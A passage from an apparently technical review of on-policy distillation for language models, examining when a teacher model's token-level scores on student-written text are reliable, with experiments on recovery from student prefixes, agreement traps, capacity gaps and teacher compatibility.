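| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | On whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | On student prefixes | 60.2% | 56.7% |

After this training, Qwen3-4B more than doubled its accuracy on the same prefixes, even though it got worse at solving problems without a prefix. A model of this size could still find the answer from the student's text, but the original teacher usually didn't.

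However, the reward also allows the trained teacher to abandon the prefix instead of repairing the student's work, and solve the problem from scratch, perhaps by going back to the long reasoning it uses in thinking mode. A teacher that did this would score well on recovery but have little to teach about the student's own line of reasoning.

In these results, a teacher's benchmark score is also a poor predictor of its recovery accuracy. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on whole problems raised its accuracy by 3.8 points when it solved problems from the start, but by only 0.5 points when it continued from student prefixes.

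### Unfamiliar text

A student's text may also hinder the teacher just because it is unfamiliar, even where it contains no mistakes. Zu and colleagues had each model continue prefixes written by the other on MATH500, where their 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% alone and their Qwen3-4B teacher 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's prefixes got longer, while the student's accuracy rose with longer prefixes from the teacher.

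Those teacher prefixes were just as unfamiliar to the student, so unfamiliar text isn't harmful in general. Good work by another model can more than make up for being unfamiliar. But each curve has to end at the accuracy of the model that wrote the prefixes, so the curves' directions alone are weak evidence of how well either model handles unfamiliar text.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher continue unfinished AIME answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The teacher's accuracy fell as the unfinished answers grew longer, and so did its confidence, measured as the highest probability it gave to any next token. They call this pattern supervision fidelity decay. The curve they fitted to the decline has its boundary at about 7,400 tokens, and at about 7,000 after the student was trained with on-policy distillation.

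Unlike the others, their experiment also tested the teacher on prefixes it had written itself, and its confidence stayed significantly higher on those. This links the loss of confidence to the student's text rather than to length. The comparison covers only confidence, so it doesn't show whether accuracy behaves the same way.

Liu and colleagues use the teacher's confidence as a stand-in for its accuracy because both fall as the student's unfinished work gets longer. But both could fall with length even if, at a given length, the teacher's more confident predictions were no more likely to be right. A teacher that continues from a student's mistake without correcting it can be highly confident in the next step. Song and Zheng report that in tests on coding and mathematics, a teacher's confidence doesn't consistently predict its reliability.

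Lower teacher confidence does change the effect of the scores. If the teacher gives every token nearly the same probability, differences between scores come almost entirely from the student's probabilities. The formula for the score suggests that training would then make the student less certain at prefixes where the teacher gives little guidance. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the teacher gave each token a probability of one third. The scores for A, B and C, which the student writes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, would be −0.59, +0.11 and +1.20. The average update would make A less likely and B and C more likely. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that the update reinforces what the student already tends to write.

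### Prefixes from the teacher and from stronger models

In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model takes several turns and runs Python code or searches documents between them. They trained students on stored prefixes, which contained all the earlier turns from another model's recorded run. The student wrote only the next turn, and the teacher scored it.

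They start from a bound on how far the training loss can be from an ideal one, which would use perfect targets at the prefixes the student really reaches:

difference ≤ sum over turns of [2B × distance between the two sets of prefixes + average teacher error]

B is the largest possible loss against the perfect target. The distance is total variation, which runs from 0, if the training prefixes have the same distribution as the student's own, to 1, if the two distributions share no prefixes. The teacher error is how much the loss changes when the teacher's predictions replace the perfect ones, averaged over the training prefixes. Fully on-policy training makes the distance zero and leaves the teacher error unchanged. Training on the teacher's prefixes is likely to reduce the teacher error and increase the distance. This is the tension between premises 1 and 3, which the bound expresses as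 a sum of two terms.

In the most relevant experiment, the teacher was always Qwen3-8B, and only the model that wrote the prefixes changed. The student did best when the teacher itself wrote them and worse when larger or stronger models did, although those models presumably make fewer mistakes. Liao and colleagues conclude that a teacher's predictions are most trustworthy on text it might have written. If they are right, unfamiliar text makes the teacher's predictions less trustworthy even when it contains no errors.

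But the experiment measured the trained student, not the teacher's predictions. A stronger model's prefixes are probably also further from anything the student would write, which would hurt under premise 1, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

They inferred in the same way that teachers stay reliable on search tasks. With the Qwen3-8B teacher, students trained on the teacher's prefixes scored 2.7 points higher in mathematics than students trained on their own prefixes, but 0.1 points lower in search. If student prefixes had made the teacher less reliable in search, training on the teacher's prefixes should have clearly helped there too. Search runs were also shorter, with at most 4 tool calls compared with 16 in mathematics, so the student had fewer chances to go wrong. They did not test the conclusion directly by having the teacher finish a student's half-completed search.

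The gains in mathematics did not rise steadily with the gap between teacher and student in Liao and colleagues' figures, although the researchers also say that the gains grew with the gap. For the same 4-billion-parameter student, the teacher's prefixes added 2.1 points with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 2.7 with Qwen3-8B and 1.4 with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, by far the strongest of the three.

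### From final answers to single tokens

Premise 3 is about the teacher's next-token predictions, so even a perfect measurement of recovery accuracy would not settle it. A teacher can recover from a prefix even if it gives a wrong next token a higher probability than the right one. Suppose it gives a wrong step a probability of 0.6 and the right step 0.4, corrects the mistake 90% of the time after the wrong step, and always succeeds after the right one. Its recovery accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 94%. If the student had given the wrong step a probability of 0.4, the step's score would be +0.41, and training would make the mistake more likely, even though a weaker student might not be able to correct it afterwards.

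The teacher may also fail to finish a solution more often than not, even though each of its predictions is almost always safe to learn from. If a solution needs 500 more tokens and the teacher has a 0.2% chance of making an error it can't recover from at each one, it will finish correctly only 37% of the time.

The test also gives the teacher an advantage it doesn't have in distillation, because once it takes over, it continues mostly its own text, where its predictions should be best. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) reports that the teacher's entropy generally falls as it writes further from a student prefix. Liu and colleagues observed a jump in confidence as soon as the teacher took over. In distillation, the teacher scores only tokens that directly follow a student prefix. A successful continuation may therefore depend little on the teacher's first prediction, which is the only one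 that training would have used.

Repetition is an extreme case. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* points out that when a student gets stuck in a loop, the teacher tends to predict the same repetition, so the two models' predictions match and the student gets no guidance. If the teacher eventually broke out of the loop and solved the problem, the recovery test would count that as a success, even though the scores on the looping text would all be close to zero.

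### An experiment that could separate the causes

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control with prefixes from the teacher or from an unrelated model. We would learn little from the simplest version, in which the teacher continues its own random answers, cut at a fixed token position. By the same reasoning they apply to the student, the teacher would score on average exactly what it scores alone, because prefixes that contain errors would be balanced by others already close to the solution. For Qwen3-4B, that would be a flat line at 61%.

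A useful control would compare student and teacher prefixes that are equally wrong. For each problem, researchers could collect answers from both models, mark the first error in each, and cut the answer off a fixed number of tokens later. They could then match the two sets by type of error and add a set of error-free prefixes from each model. The teacher, prompt, thinking mode setting, prefix length and number of tokens left to write would all have to stay the same.

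Another model could rewrite each of the student's prefixes in the teacher's usual style while keeping every step, including the mistake. This would isolate the effect of unfamiliar writing even more directly. If the teacher recovered much more often from the rewritten prefixes, the student's style would be the cause of the failures, whereas if it did equally badly, the cause would be the mistake itself.

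Researchers could also test the teacher's predictions directly. At each student prefix, they could force each of the teacher's five most likely next tokens in turn and have the student finish the answer 64 times from each. If its predictions are sound, the teacher should give higher probabilities to tokens after which the student succeeds more often. With 1,000 prefixes, this would take 320,000 continuations. Each success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too noisy for judging most individual tokens. The results could still show whether the teacher's ranking is right on average, and how quickly that changes after the student's first mistake.

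## Why the teacher's agreement with a token does not show that the token is right

A token that follows naturally from a mistake can score well, because the teacher predicts it from text that includes the mistake. Premise 4 holds only if the teacher gives low scores to mistaken tokens and not to correct ones. Either condition can fail, even when the teacher could still solve the problem from the student's prefix.

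### The ice cubes in the frying pan

Thinking Machines show the scores for a real answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, taken from the SimpleBench benchmark. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, although the question looks like arithmetic. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, did the arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, solves it correctly.

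The tokens that got the heaviest penalties began the phrases that led the student into error. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

This is a sensible way to assign blame. The student's mistake was treating the question as an arithmetic problem, and if it stops doing that, the wrong answer will disappear too. Penalizing the answer directly could even do harm, by teaching the student to write results that don't follow from its working.

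But the method then depends on the teacher's predictions at a few tokens. If the teacher had also failed to account for the melting, the opening phrases, the sums and the final answer would all have scored about zero, and a completely wrong answer would have produced almost no training signal. If the teacher had been more likely than the student to do arithmetic, training would have reinforced the mistake. Thinking Machines chose this example to illustrate the method, using a teacher almost sixty times the student's size that could answer the question correctly. The example shows that the scores can identify where an answer goes wrong, but not how often they do.

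The student's mistake was also partly an omission, because it never mentioned melting. The teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote, so it can penalize the omission only indirectly, by giving a low score to what the student wrote at a point where the teacher would have mentioned melting.

### A reader who learns to expect mistakes

A made-up calculation, not meant as a theory of how language models work, shows how a good predictor can stop correcting mistakes. A reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to an author being careful and 0.1 to the author being careless. A careful author makes a mistake in 1% of steps and corrects 80% of those mistakes, while a careless author makes a mistake in 30% of steps and corrects 10% of them.

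The reader then sees a slip. The probability that the author is careful and slips is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that the author is careless and slips is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chance that this author is careful therefore drops to 0.009/0.039, or 23%. The chance of a correction is 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 26%. If the author does not correct the slip, the chance of a correction at the next opportunity falls to about 14%, by the same reasoning.

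| What the reader expects | Before any slip | After one slip | After the author leaves it standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author is careful | 90% | 23% | 6% |
| The author would correct a slip | 73% | 26% | 14% |
| The next new step contains a slip | 4% | 23% | 28% |

Suppose the author really is careless. We can treat the reader's predictions as the teacher's probabilities and the author's habits as the student's. The first slip scores ln(0.039/0.30), or about −2.0, and leaving it uncorrected scores −0.2. A second slip then scores ln(0.28/0.30), or about −0.06, although it is just as wrong as the first.

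The reader has reasoned correctly throughout. The penalties shrink because the predictions become a better fit to this author.

A real teacher may do better than this reader. Developers train strong models to notice and fix errors, so a real teacher may keep correcting them regardless of who seems to have written the text, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

### Teachers that follow the student's mistake

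Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OPD-Aha* with questions about images. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original student that also saw a close-up of the relevant part of the image. They gave the teacher longer and longer beginnings of responses that the student had got wrong. Each time, they compared how likely the teacher was to give the correct answer or the student's wrong one.

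The teacher favored the correct answer when given only a short beginning of the student's response, but switched to the student's wrong answer near the midpoint. The two models' predictions also converged, so the difference that drives training largely disappeared.

The image still affected the teacher's predictions, however. Qiu and colleagues ran the teacher again on the same text, with a plain block of color in place of the close-up. The close-up shifted the teacher's predictions towards the correct answer relative to the plain block, but not by enough to outweigh the student's text. An ordinary score does not show this effect because it compares the teacher only with the student.

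This teacher had better information than the student but no greater ability, so a larger model might take longer to start agreeing with a wrong answer. Late in a wrong answer, the text may also state the wrong conclusion, and any good predictor would then assign a high probability to the student repeating it. The flip to agreement at the midpoint is harder to explain this way.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Its teacher was the student model with the reference solution added to its prompt. The average KL divergence between the two was small on both correct and wrong answers. The paper presents this as a description and warns that the training signal can still be informative when the average is small. Two copies of one network tend to use the same wording, which keeps the average low whether or not the reasoning is right.

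The teacher showed some signs of reacting to mistakes. On the student's own answers, it gave an average of 6–8% of its probability to tokens from phrases associated with correction, such as "wait" and "actually", compared with less than 2% on versions of the answers that it had rewritten. These words also occur in sound reasoning, so the difference is only suggestive.

Even a teacher that would start correcting the student at every step can teach it only how to begin the correction. Suppose the student has written "4 + 3 = 7, and" and the teacher's most likely next token is "wait", but the student writes "7". The teacher then predicts what follows "4 + 3 = 7, and 7", and its most likely token may again be "wait". *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* points out that the student can learn from this to write "wait" but gets no examples of what should come after it. Whether the student can then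 finish the correction depends on its own ability.

Agreement can also grow while the teacher becomes less useful. In multilingual reasoning, *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found that as the text grew longer, the teacher's and student's probabilities for the student's tokens became more similar, while recovery accuracy fell. Some of this similarity may be harmless, since the later steps of any solution leave fewer choices.

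Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, call a long stretch of agreement on a faulty prefix a "low-KL agreement trap". More than 60% of the student answers they examined had at least one extended stretch of low KL. That figure counts harmless agreement on correct reasoning along with the traps. It also depends on their threshold, which they set from the lowest KL reached in recent answers, so most answers would fall below a generous threshold.

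They also found that updates from tokens before such a stretch aligned better with the overall change in the student's parameters than updates from tokens within or after it. This supports their view that the later tokens teach less. But tokens on which the student and teacher disagree more also contribute more to the overall change, so some of that alignment is expected.

### Low scores on text that is right

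A low score can also come from a preference for another style or method, as when a teacher that favors geometric proofs gives a low score to an algebraic one. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), only some of the teacher's preferences improve the student's chance of reaching the right answer.

Much of the disagreement early in training appears to come from style. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that tokens related to style received larger scores on average for the initial student, even where both models expressed the same mathematical idea. *DiffGate* (2026) found that the largest disagreements in failed answers were often on ordinary words or variable names, away from the reasoning error.

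These tokens matter because a minority of positions accounts for most of the disagreement between student and teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scored 5.24 million token positions in mathematics answers, and the 20% with the highest reverse KL contributed 94% of the loss. If many of those positions involve wording, much of the training teaches the student to sound like the teacher. This need not hurt accuracy, but it isn't the correction described in premise 4.

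### Whether the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) sorted tokens by whether the student and teacher agreed on them and whether the final answer was correct. The student was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion. The two models counted as agreeing on a token when the teacher's probability for it was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's.

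The largest group, with 67.84% of all tokens, was tokens that the models agreed on but that appeared in wrong answers. Its size mostly follows from how common wrong answers and agreement both were. Wrong answers contained 74% of the tokens, and the models agreed on 92% of all tokens, so the overlap would be 68% if agreement were unrelated to whether the answer was wrong.

It is more informative to compare the rate of disagreement in correct and wrong answers, which Ma's figures allow:

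| Models and problems | Disagreement in correct answers | Disagreement in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, all problems | 6.2% of tokens | 8.1% of tokens |
| Qwen3, problems the teacher solved four times out of four | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all problems | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The teacher disagreed with tokens in wrong answers only slightly more often than in right ones, even on problems it reliably solved from scratch. Its disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of whether an answer will be right.

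The high rate of agreement in wrong answers doesn't refute premise 4, though. One bad token can ruin a thousand-token answer, and a perfect teacher might agree with the other 999. The disagreements in correct answers are a bigger problem for the premise. Correct answers averaged 793 tokens, so about 49 tokens in each were disagreements. Some may be mistakes that the student later fixed, and others are tokens that the teacher found more likely than the student did, but many are probably harmless differences.

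Other studies compared whole answers using AUROC, which here is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. *DiffGate* found almost identical average disagreement in correct and wrong mathematics answers. On programming problems, disagreement averaged 0.551 per token in wrong answers and 0.478 in correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.60. Total disagreement can look more predictive than average disagreement because longer answers accumulate more of it and are also wrong more often.

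*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the most favorable result. The average difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.690 for two teachers. Because this measure uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, a few very unlikely tokens can't dominate the average. The test used 120 answers to AIME 2024 problems, and only 17 were correct, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Some of the separation could also come from the difficulty of the problems instead of the quality of the reasoning, since easier problems may produce both more correct answers and more agreement.

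### Why wording can drown out correctness

An identity in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) helps to explain these weak results. Add up the scores in each of the student's correct answers, and average those totals:

average total = ln(teacher's accuracy / student's accuracy) − reverse KL between the two models' correct answers

The reverse KL here measures how differently the two models write when they are right. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 80% of the time and the student 40%. The first term is then ln 2, or 0.69. If differences in wording and method add 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens, the second term is 50, and subtracting it from the first gives an average total of about −49.

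For wrong answers, the first term becomes ln(0.20/0.60), or −1.10, and with the same differences in wording the average total is about −51. The teacher's much higher accuracy moves the total by only 1.8, which normal variation between answers could easily hide.

Most of that 1.8 might still fall on one token, as in the ice-cube example, and it would stand out clearly there. So a total that gives little information about an answer can include a very useful score, but a developer who looks only at the total can't find it.

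The identity also clarifies a result from *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls an answer conflicting if it is correct but has a negative total, or wrong but has a positive total. On average over training, 48.63% of answers conflicted in one pair of models and 68.23% in another.

In both pairs, however, more than 92% of all totals were negative, as expected, because the student's average score at any prefix can't be above zero. Positive totals were so rare that nearly nine in ten conflicts must have been correct answers with negative totals. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* found negative totals for more than 99% of correct answers in two related self-distillation setups. Since almost all totals are negative, a conflict often means little more than that the student worded a correct answer differently than the teacher would have.

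A negative total also doesn't mean that training will make the correct answer less likely. The average update can raise the probability of a token with a negative score if the alternatives score worse, as in the earlier three-token example.

Gan and colleagues tested how misleading the conflicts were by training a student only on the conflicting answers. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.30% to 43.41%, close to the 44.34% from training on all the answers. If the scores in conflicting answers had mostly pushed the student the wrong way, its accuracy should have fallen. Those answers still did some harm, since leaving them out raised accuracy to 49.43%.

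### Comparison with a process reward model

Thinking Machines comp
ares on-policy distillation to process reward modeling, in which a separate model scores each step of a solution, and cites *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). Both methods give feedback throughout the answer, but a process reward model is trained to predict whether a step is correct, whereas the teacher's probabilities measure how likely the teacher is to write each token.

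The difference shows up in the student's solution to 4 + 3 × 5, assuming that each model does its job well:

| Student's text | Teacher's score | Process reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "=" after "4 + 3" | Low | Low once the step is complete |
| "7 × 5 = 35" | Near zero if the teacher follows the mistake | Depends on the training labels |
| The final answer, 35 | Near zero | Low |
| A correct step in unusual wording | Can be low | High |

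The second row is also difficult for process reward models. The step is valid, since seven times five is 35, but it doesn't help solve the problem. People labeling steps have to decide whether to judge them by validity or by usefulness. One alternative is to measure how often the student succeeds after each choice. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* does this by collecting many answers that share a beginning and counting how many end correctly after each next token.

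*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a condition under which the teacher's scores work as well as such a measure. A small step towards the teacher at one prefix lowers the reverse KL whenever the scores differ between tokens. It raises the expected reward only if the student tends to succeed more often after tokens with higher scores. In the three-token example, the average update mainly moves probability from A to B. This brings the student closer to the teacher whatever these tokens lead to, but the student gets more answers right only if it does better after B than after A.

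Process reward models need labeled steps, and a student can learn to exploit their errors. A student trained on the teacher's scores can at worst learn to write what the teacher would write, including how the teacher would continue after a mistake. With full-vocabulary scoring, the scores also show which tokens the teacher would be more likely to write instead, while a process reward model only grades the steps the student wrote.

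Knowing whether the final answer is correct does not show whether each token is right. Ma considers any rule that weights a token using only the models' disagreement on it and whether the final answer was correct. Such a rule must give the same weight to two tokens in a wrong answer if the models disagree on them equally, even if one comes before the first mistake and the other long after it. Ma names three kinds of information that could distinguish the two tokens: labels on individual steps, the teacher's own continuations from the student's prefix, and a comparison with a correct answer to the same problem that shows where the answers diverge. All three need extra labels or computation.

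## Why the strongest teacher is not always the best one

Accuracy matters because a teacher's scores can be wrong, but the most accurate teacher isn't always the best choice. The student learns more from a teacher whose habits resemble its own, such as how it lays out a solution and where it is uncertain. The teacher also needs skills or knowledge the student lacks. A larger model can be much more accurate than the student and still write in an unfamiliar way or have nothing new to teach.

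### Two teachers with similar scores

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher has capabilities beyond what the student has already encountered in training.

One test of compatibility between teacher and student used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without post-training, as the student. One teacher was the released Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning on mathematics, so like the student it had never gone through Qwen's own post-training. The released model scored slightly higher on three sets of competition problems, but the teacher built from the base model produced the better student.

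That teacher also started with a higher top-k overlap, measured over each model's 16 most likely tokens. The released model's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's accuracy did not. Li and colleagues conclude that an early mismatch does lasting damage. However, part of the gap could come from the choice of problems. The distillation used the same problems as the base-model teacher's reinforcement learning, and a later experiment in the paper found that reusing a teacher's training problems improves distillation.

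### Higher scores with nothing new behind them

The second condition explains why some larger teachers fail even when they write much like the student. Li and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen as the student and compared two teachers. One was the 7-billion version, trained with the same recipe as the student, and the other was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is the 7-billion version after further reinforcement learning. They ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models. In both families, the teacher with further training helped the student much more than the plain larger model, which helped little.

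The further-trained teachers also score higher, so their students had more to gain. To allow for this, Li and colleagues divided each student's gain by the original gap between student and teacher. Students of the further-trained teachers still closed a much larger share of that gap.

Li and colleagues' reverse-distillation experiments are more surprising. They took JustRL-1.5B, which is the DeepSeek 1.5B model after reinforcement learning, and trained it with the original DeepSeek 1.5B as its teacher. The student's accuracy fell back almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning. They then used DeepSeek 7B as the teacher. Although this model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student's accuracy fell to about the same level, along a nearly identical path.

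So a teacher that was better than the student made the student worse. Li and colleagues infer that the 1.5B and 7B teachers make almost the same predictions on the student's text. On this reading, the 7B model follows the same patterns as the 1.5B model but executes them better, and a small student can copy only the patterns. But the evidence is mainly that the two accuracy curves look alike. Comparing the teachers' probabilities directly would be more convincing, because two teachers could disagree about many tokens and still leave a student at the same accuracy.

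### An earlier copy that restored a lost skill

When Thinking Machines built a company assistant, an earlier copy of the student worked well as the teacher. Distilling from that copy on general chat prompts, unrelated to the company documents, raised instruction following from 79% to 83% and the score on questions about the company from 36% to 41%.

This teacher was the same size as the student and knew far less about the company, scoring only 18% on questions about it. Its one advantage was the skill that the student had partly lost. The student's extra five points on those questions can't have come from the teacher's knowledge. Perhaps the student became better at answering questions in general, and so made better use of what it had already learned.

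Li and colleagues did nearly the same thing to JustRL-1.5B and erased what it had learned. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues used mathematics prompts, where the student had improved on its earlier version, while Thinking Machines used chat prompts, where the student had got worse. If Thinking Machines had used questions about the company, distilling from the original model might have lowered the student's score back towards 18%.

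### What changes when distillation works

Li and colleagues trained one student, DeepSeek 1.5B, with each of two teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B, but it didn't improve with the slightly stronger DeepSeek 7B as its teacher.

In the successful pairing, the overlap between the two models' top-k tokens rose from about 72% to 91%. The tokens in both models' top 16 held 97–99% of each model's probability throughout. Training on these shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on all of the student's top 16, while training only on tokens in just one model's top 16 worked much worse.

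An overlap of 72% means about 11 or 12 of the 16 tokens match, and 91% means 14 or 15. The tokens that joined the shared set came from the 1–3% of probability outside it. Successful training therefore mostly shifts probability among tokens the student already favored, and the rise in overlap is more a sign of that success than the main change. But the 97–99% is an average, so at a few positions the teacher may favor a token the student almost never writes.

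The DeepSeek 7B teacher's training loss, which measures disagreement with the student, started much smaller than JustRL-1.5B's and gave weaker updates, so the teacher didn't fail because it was too different from the student. Its scores were also at least as closely related to correctness, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, against 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that its corrections at different tokens partly cancel out when combined into one update, but they haven't tested this.

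### Bringing the two models closer

When the student's habits don't match the teacher's, the developer can first train the student on answers the teacher wrote. Li and colleagues had the released Qwen3-4B write 200,000 answers to mathematics problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to copy them. On-policy distillation with the same teacher then started with a higher overlap with the teacher and reached a higher accuracy than it did without this step. But the step also gave the student extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching habits.

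Training the student to copy the teacher before distillation can also do harm. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that this hurt when the teacher was weaker than the student, and hurt more as the difference grew. In that case, the student loses some of what it did better than the teacher before distillation begins.

The developer can instead choose prompts that suit the teacher. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, Li and colleagues changed only the instructions around each problem, using the wording from the teacher's reinforcement learning. The student then recovered roughly 85% of the teacher's performance, up from roughly 80%.

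The student also did better when it trained on problems from the teacher's reinforcement learning than on other mathematics problems. But this made its predictions much less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems. Overlap was lower throughout the run on the teacher's problems, although the student put more of its probability on the shared tokens.

### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers noticed this before on-policy distillation became common, and they call it the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that each student size has one best teacher size.

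In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the student first got better at predicting text, then got worse. The KL divergence between the two models grew steadily, which suggests that better teachers were harder to imitate. The teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. Song and Zheng point out that the best teacher also depends on the student's training budget.

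These experiments concern pretraining, and the prefixes came from a fixed collection of web text, so the teacher never had to continue a student's mistakes. In on-policy distillation it does, which could be another reason for strong teachers to fail. Busbridge and colleagues also trained all their teachers on the same kind of text. Because those teachers had similar habits, one number was enough to summarize each of them, whereas the teachers that Li and colleagues compared had similar scores but very different effects.

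Bao and colleagues measured how model size affects distillation on student-written text. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used each to teach students of all five sizes. The smallest student scored highest, 40.8%, with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, and dropped to 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. The 14-billion-parameter student kept improving as its teachers got larger, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student outperformed its teacher.

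They fitted a formula to the results, with S and T for the student's and teacher's parameters in billions:

student's error = 0.97 × S^−0.30 × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

The formula treats a teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, and uses the error of a teacher of that size. For two equally accurate teachers no larger than the student, the formula predicts that the one with ten times the parameters would leave the student with almost twice the error. There is little data behind this size effect. In the 25 main runs, accuracy rose almost perfectly regularly with teacher size, so Bao and colleagues could separate the two only by adding five runs whose teachers had themselves been trained by distillation. Those teachers may have been worse because of that training rather than their size.

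*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports that a much stronger teacher can add little. Its student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 8.7% on four competitions. In one run the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, and in the other it was Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. Both runs capped the most extreme token scores.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student after distillation |
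| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 34.4% |

The larger teacher scored more than 20 points higher than the smaller one, but its student gained only one more point. When the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smaller teacher produced a slightly better student, at 28.6% against 28.1% over seven benchmarks. The paper describes the larger teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table lists 13.5% for that pairing.

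Li and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning suited the same base student well, but their teacher had started from a base model, whereas this teacher had started from a post-trained model. Similarly, in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-8B-Base slightly better than Qwen3-32B did.

### Choosing a teacher for each token

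Different teachers may be best for different parts of one answer. *Compatibility Matters* tests this with two teachers and a Qwen3 student of 4 billion parameters. At each prefix, the program picks a teacher by one of two rules. It can take the more confident teacher, meaning the one with lower entropy, or the one whose predictions are closer to the student's. For closeness it mostly uses the Hellinger distance:

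distance = √(½ × Σ (√p(v) − √q(v))²)

The distance is 0 when the models' predictions are identical and 1 when the models have no possible tokens in common. It is 0.42 in the earlier three-token example.

In one task, the student had to solve a competition problem and write a kernel, a short program for a graphics processor, in the same answer. In the other, it wrote only a kernel, with thinking mode on. The table shows how often a single attempt was fully correct:

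| Teacher | Problem and kernel | Kernel only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before distillation) | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Kernel specialist throughout | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Mathematics or reasoning teacher throughout | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Specialist for each section of the answer | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| More confident teacher at each token | 2.4% | 22.4% |
| Closer teacher at each token | 4.4% | 14.3% |

In the kernel-only task, either teacher alone made the student worse, but choosing between them token by token more than doubled the student's accuracy. In the first task, the confidence rule also blended the two teachers and used top-k scoring, so the results in that column don't depend only on the choice of rule. In a third task, on ordinary programming, the differences were small.

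*Compatibility Matters* suggests that the best rule changed because closeness matters more when the teachers are fine-tuned versions of the student, while confidence matters more when both teachers are unrelated to it. But the same 8-billion-parameter kernel specialist was used in both tasks, and it can't be a fine-tuned version of a 4-billion-parameter student. The explanation therefore doesn't fit the experiments well, and a developer couldn't have relied on it to pick the rule in advance.

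### Whether compatibility can be measured in advance

A more general objection is that "compatible" only describes teachers that turned out to work. The two conditions Li and colleagues propose can explain almost any failure afterwards. A failure with low overlap can be blamed on mismatched habits, and one with high overlap on a teacher that had nothing new to offer. Answering this objection requires a measure that ranks teachers before training starts.

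Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, first tested what "new" might mean. A further-trained teacher can usually solve more of the training problems, so perhaps the student simply benefits from more correct guidance. They built one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers of a student had solved and another that both had failed, judging by one attempt each. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points:

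| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B, further trained | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether the teacher could solve the problems. This fits the idea that the student learns a general way of working, which a teacher can show even in a solution that reaches the wrong answer.

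Yang and colleagues propose that part of this way of working is keeping several options open at the right tokens. They record each model's entropy at every token of a student answer and correlate the two sequences. A high correlation means the models are uncertain at the same tokens. On one answer, the correlation between DeepSeek 1.5B and JustRL-1.5B rose from 0.85 before distillation to 0.99 afterwards.

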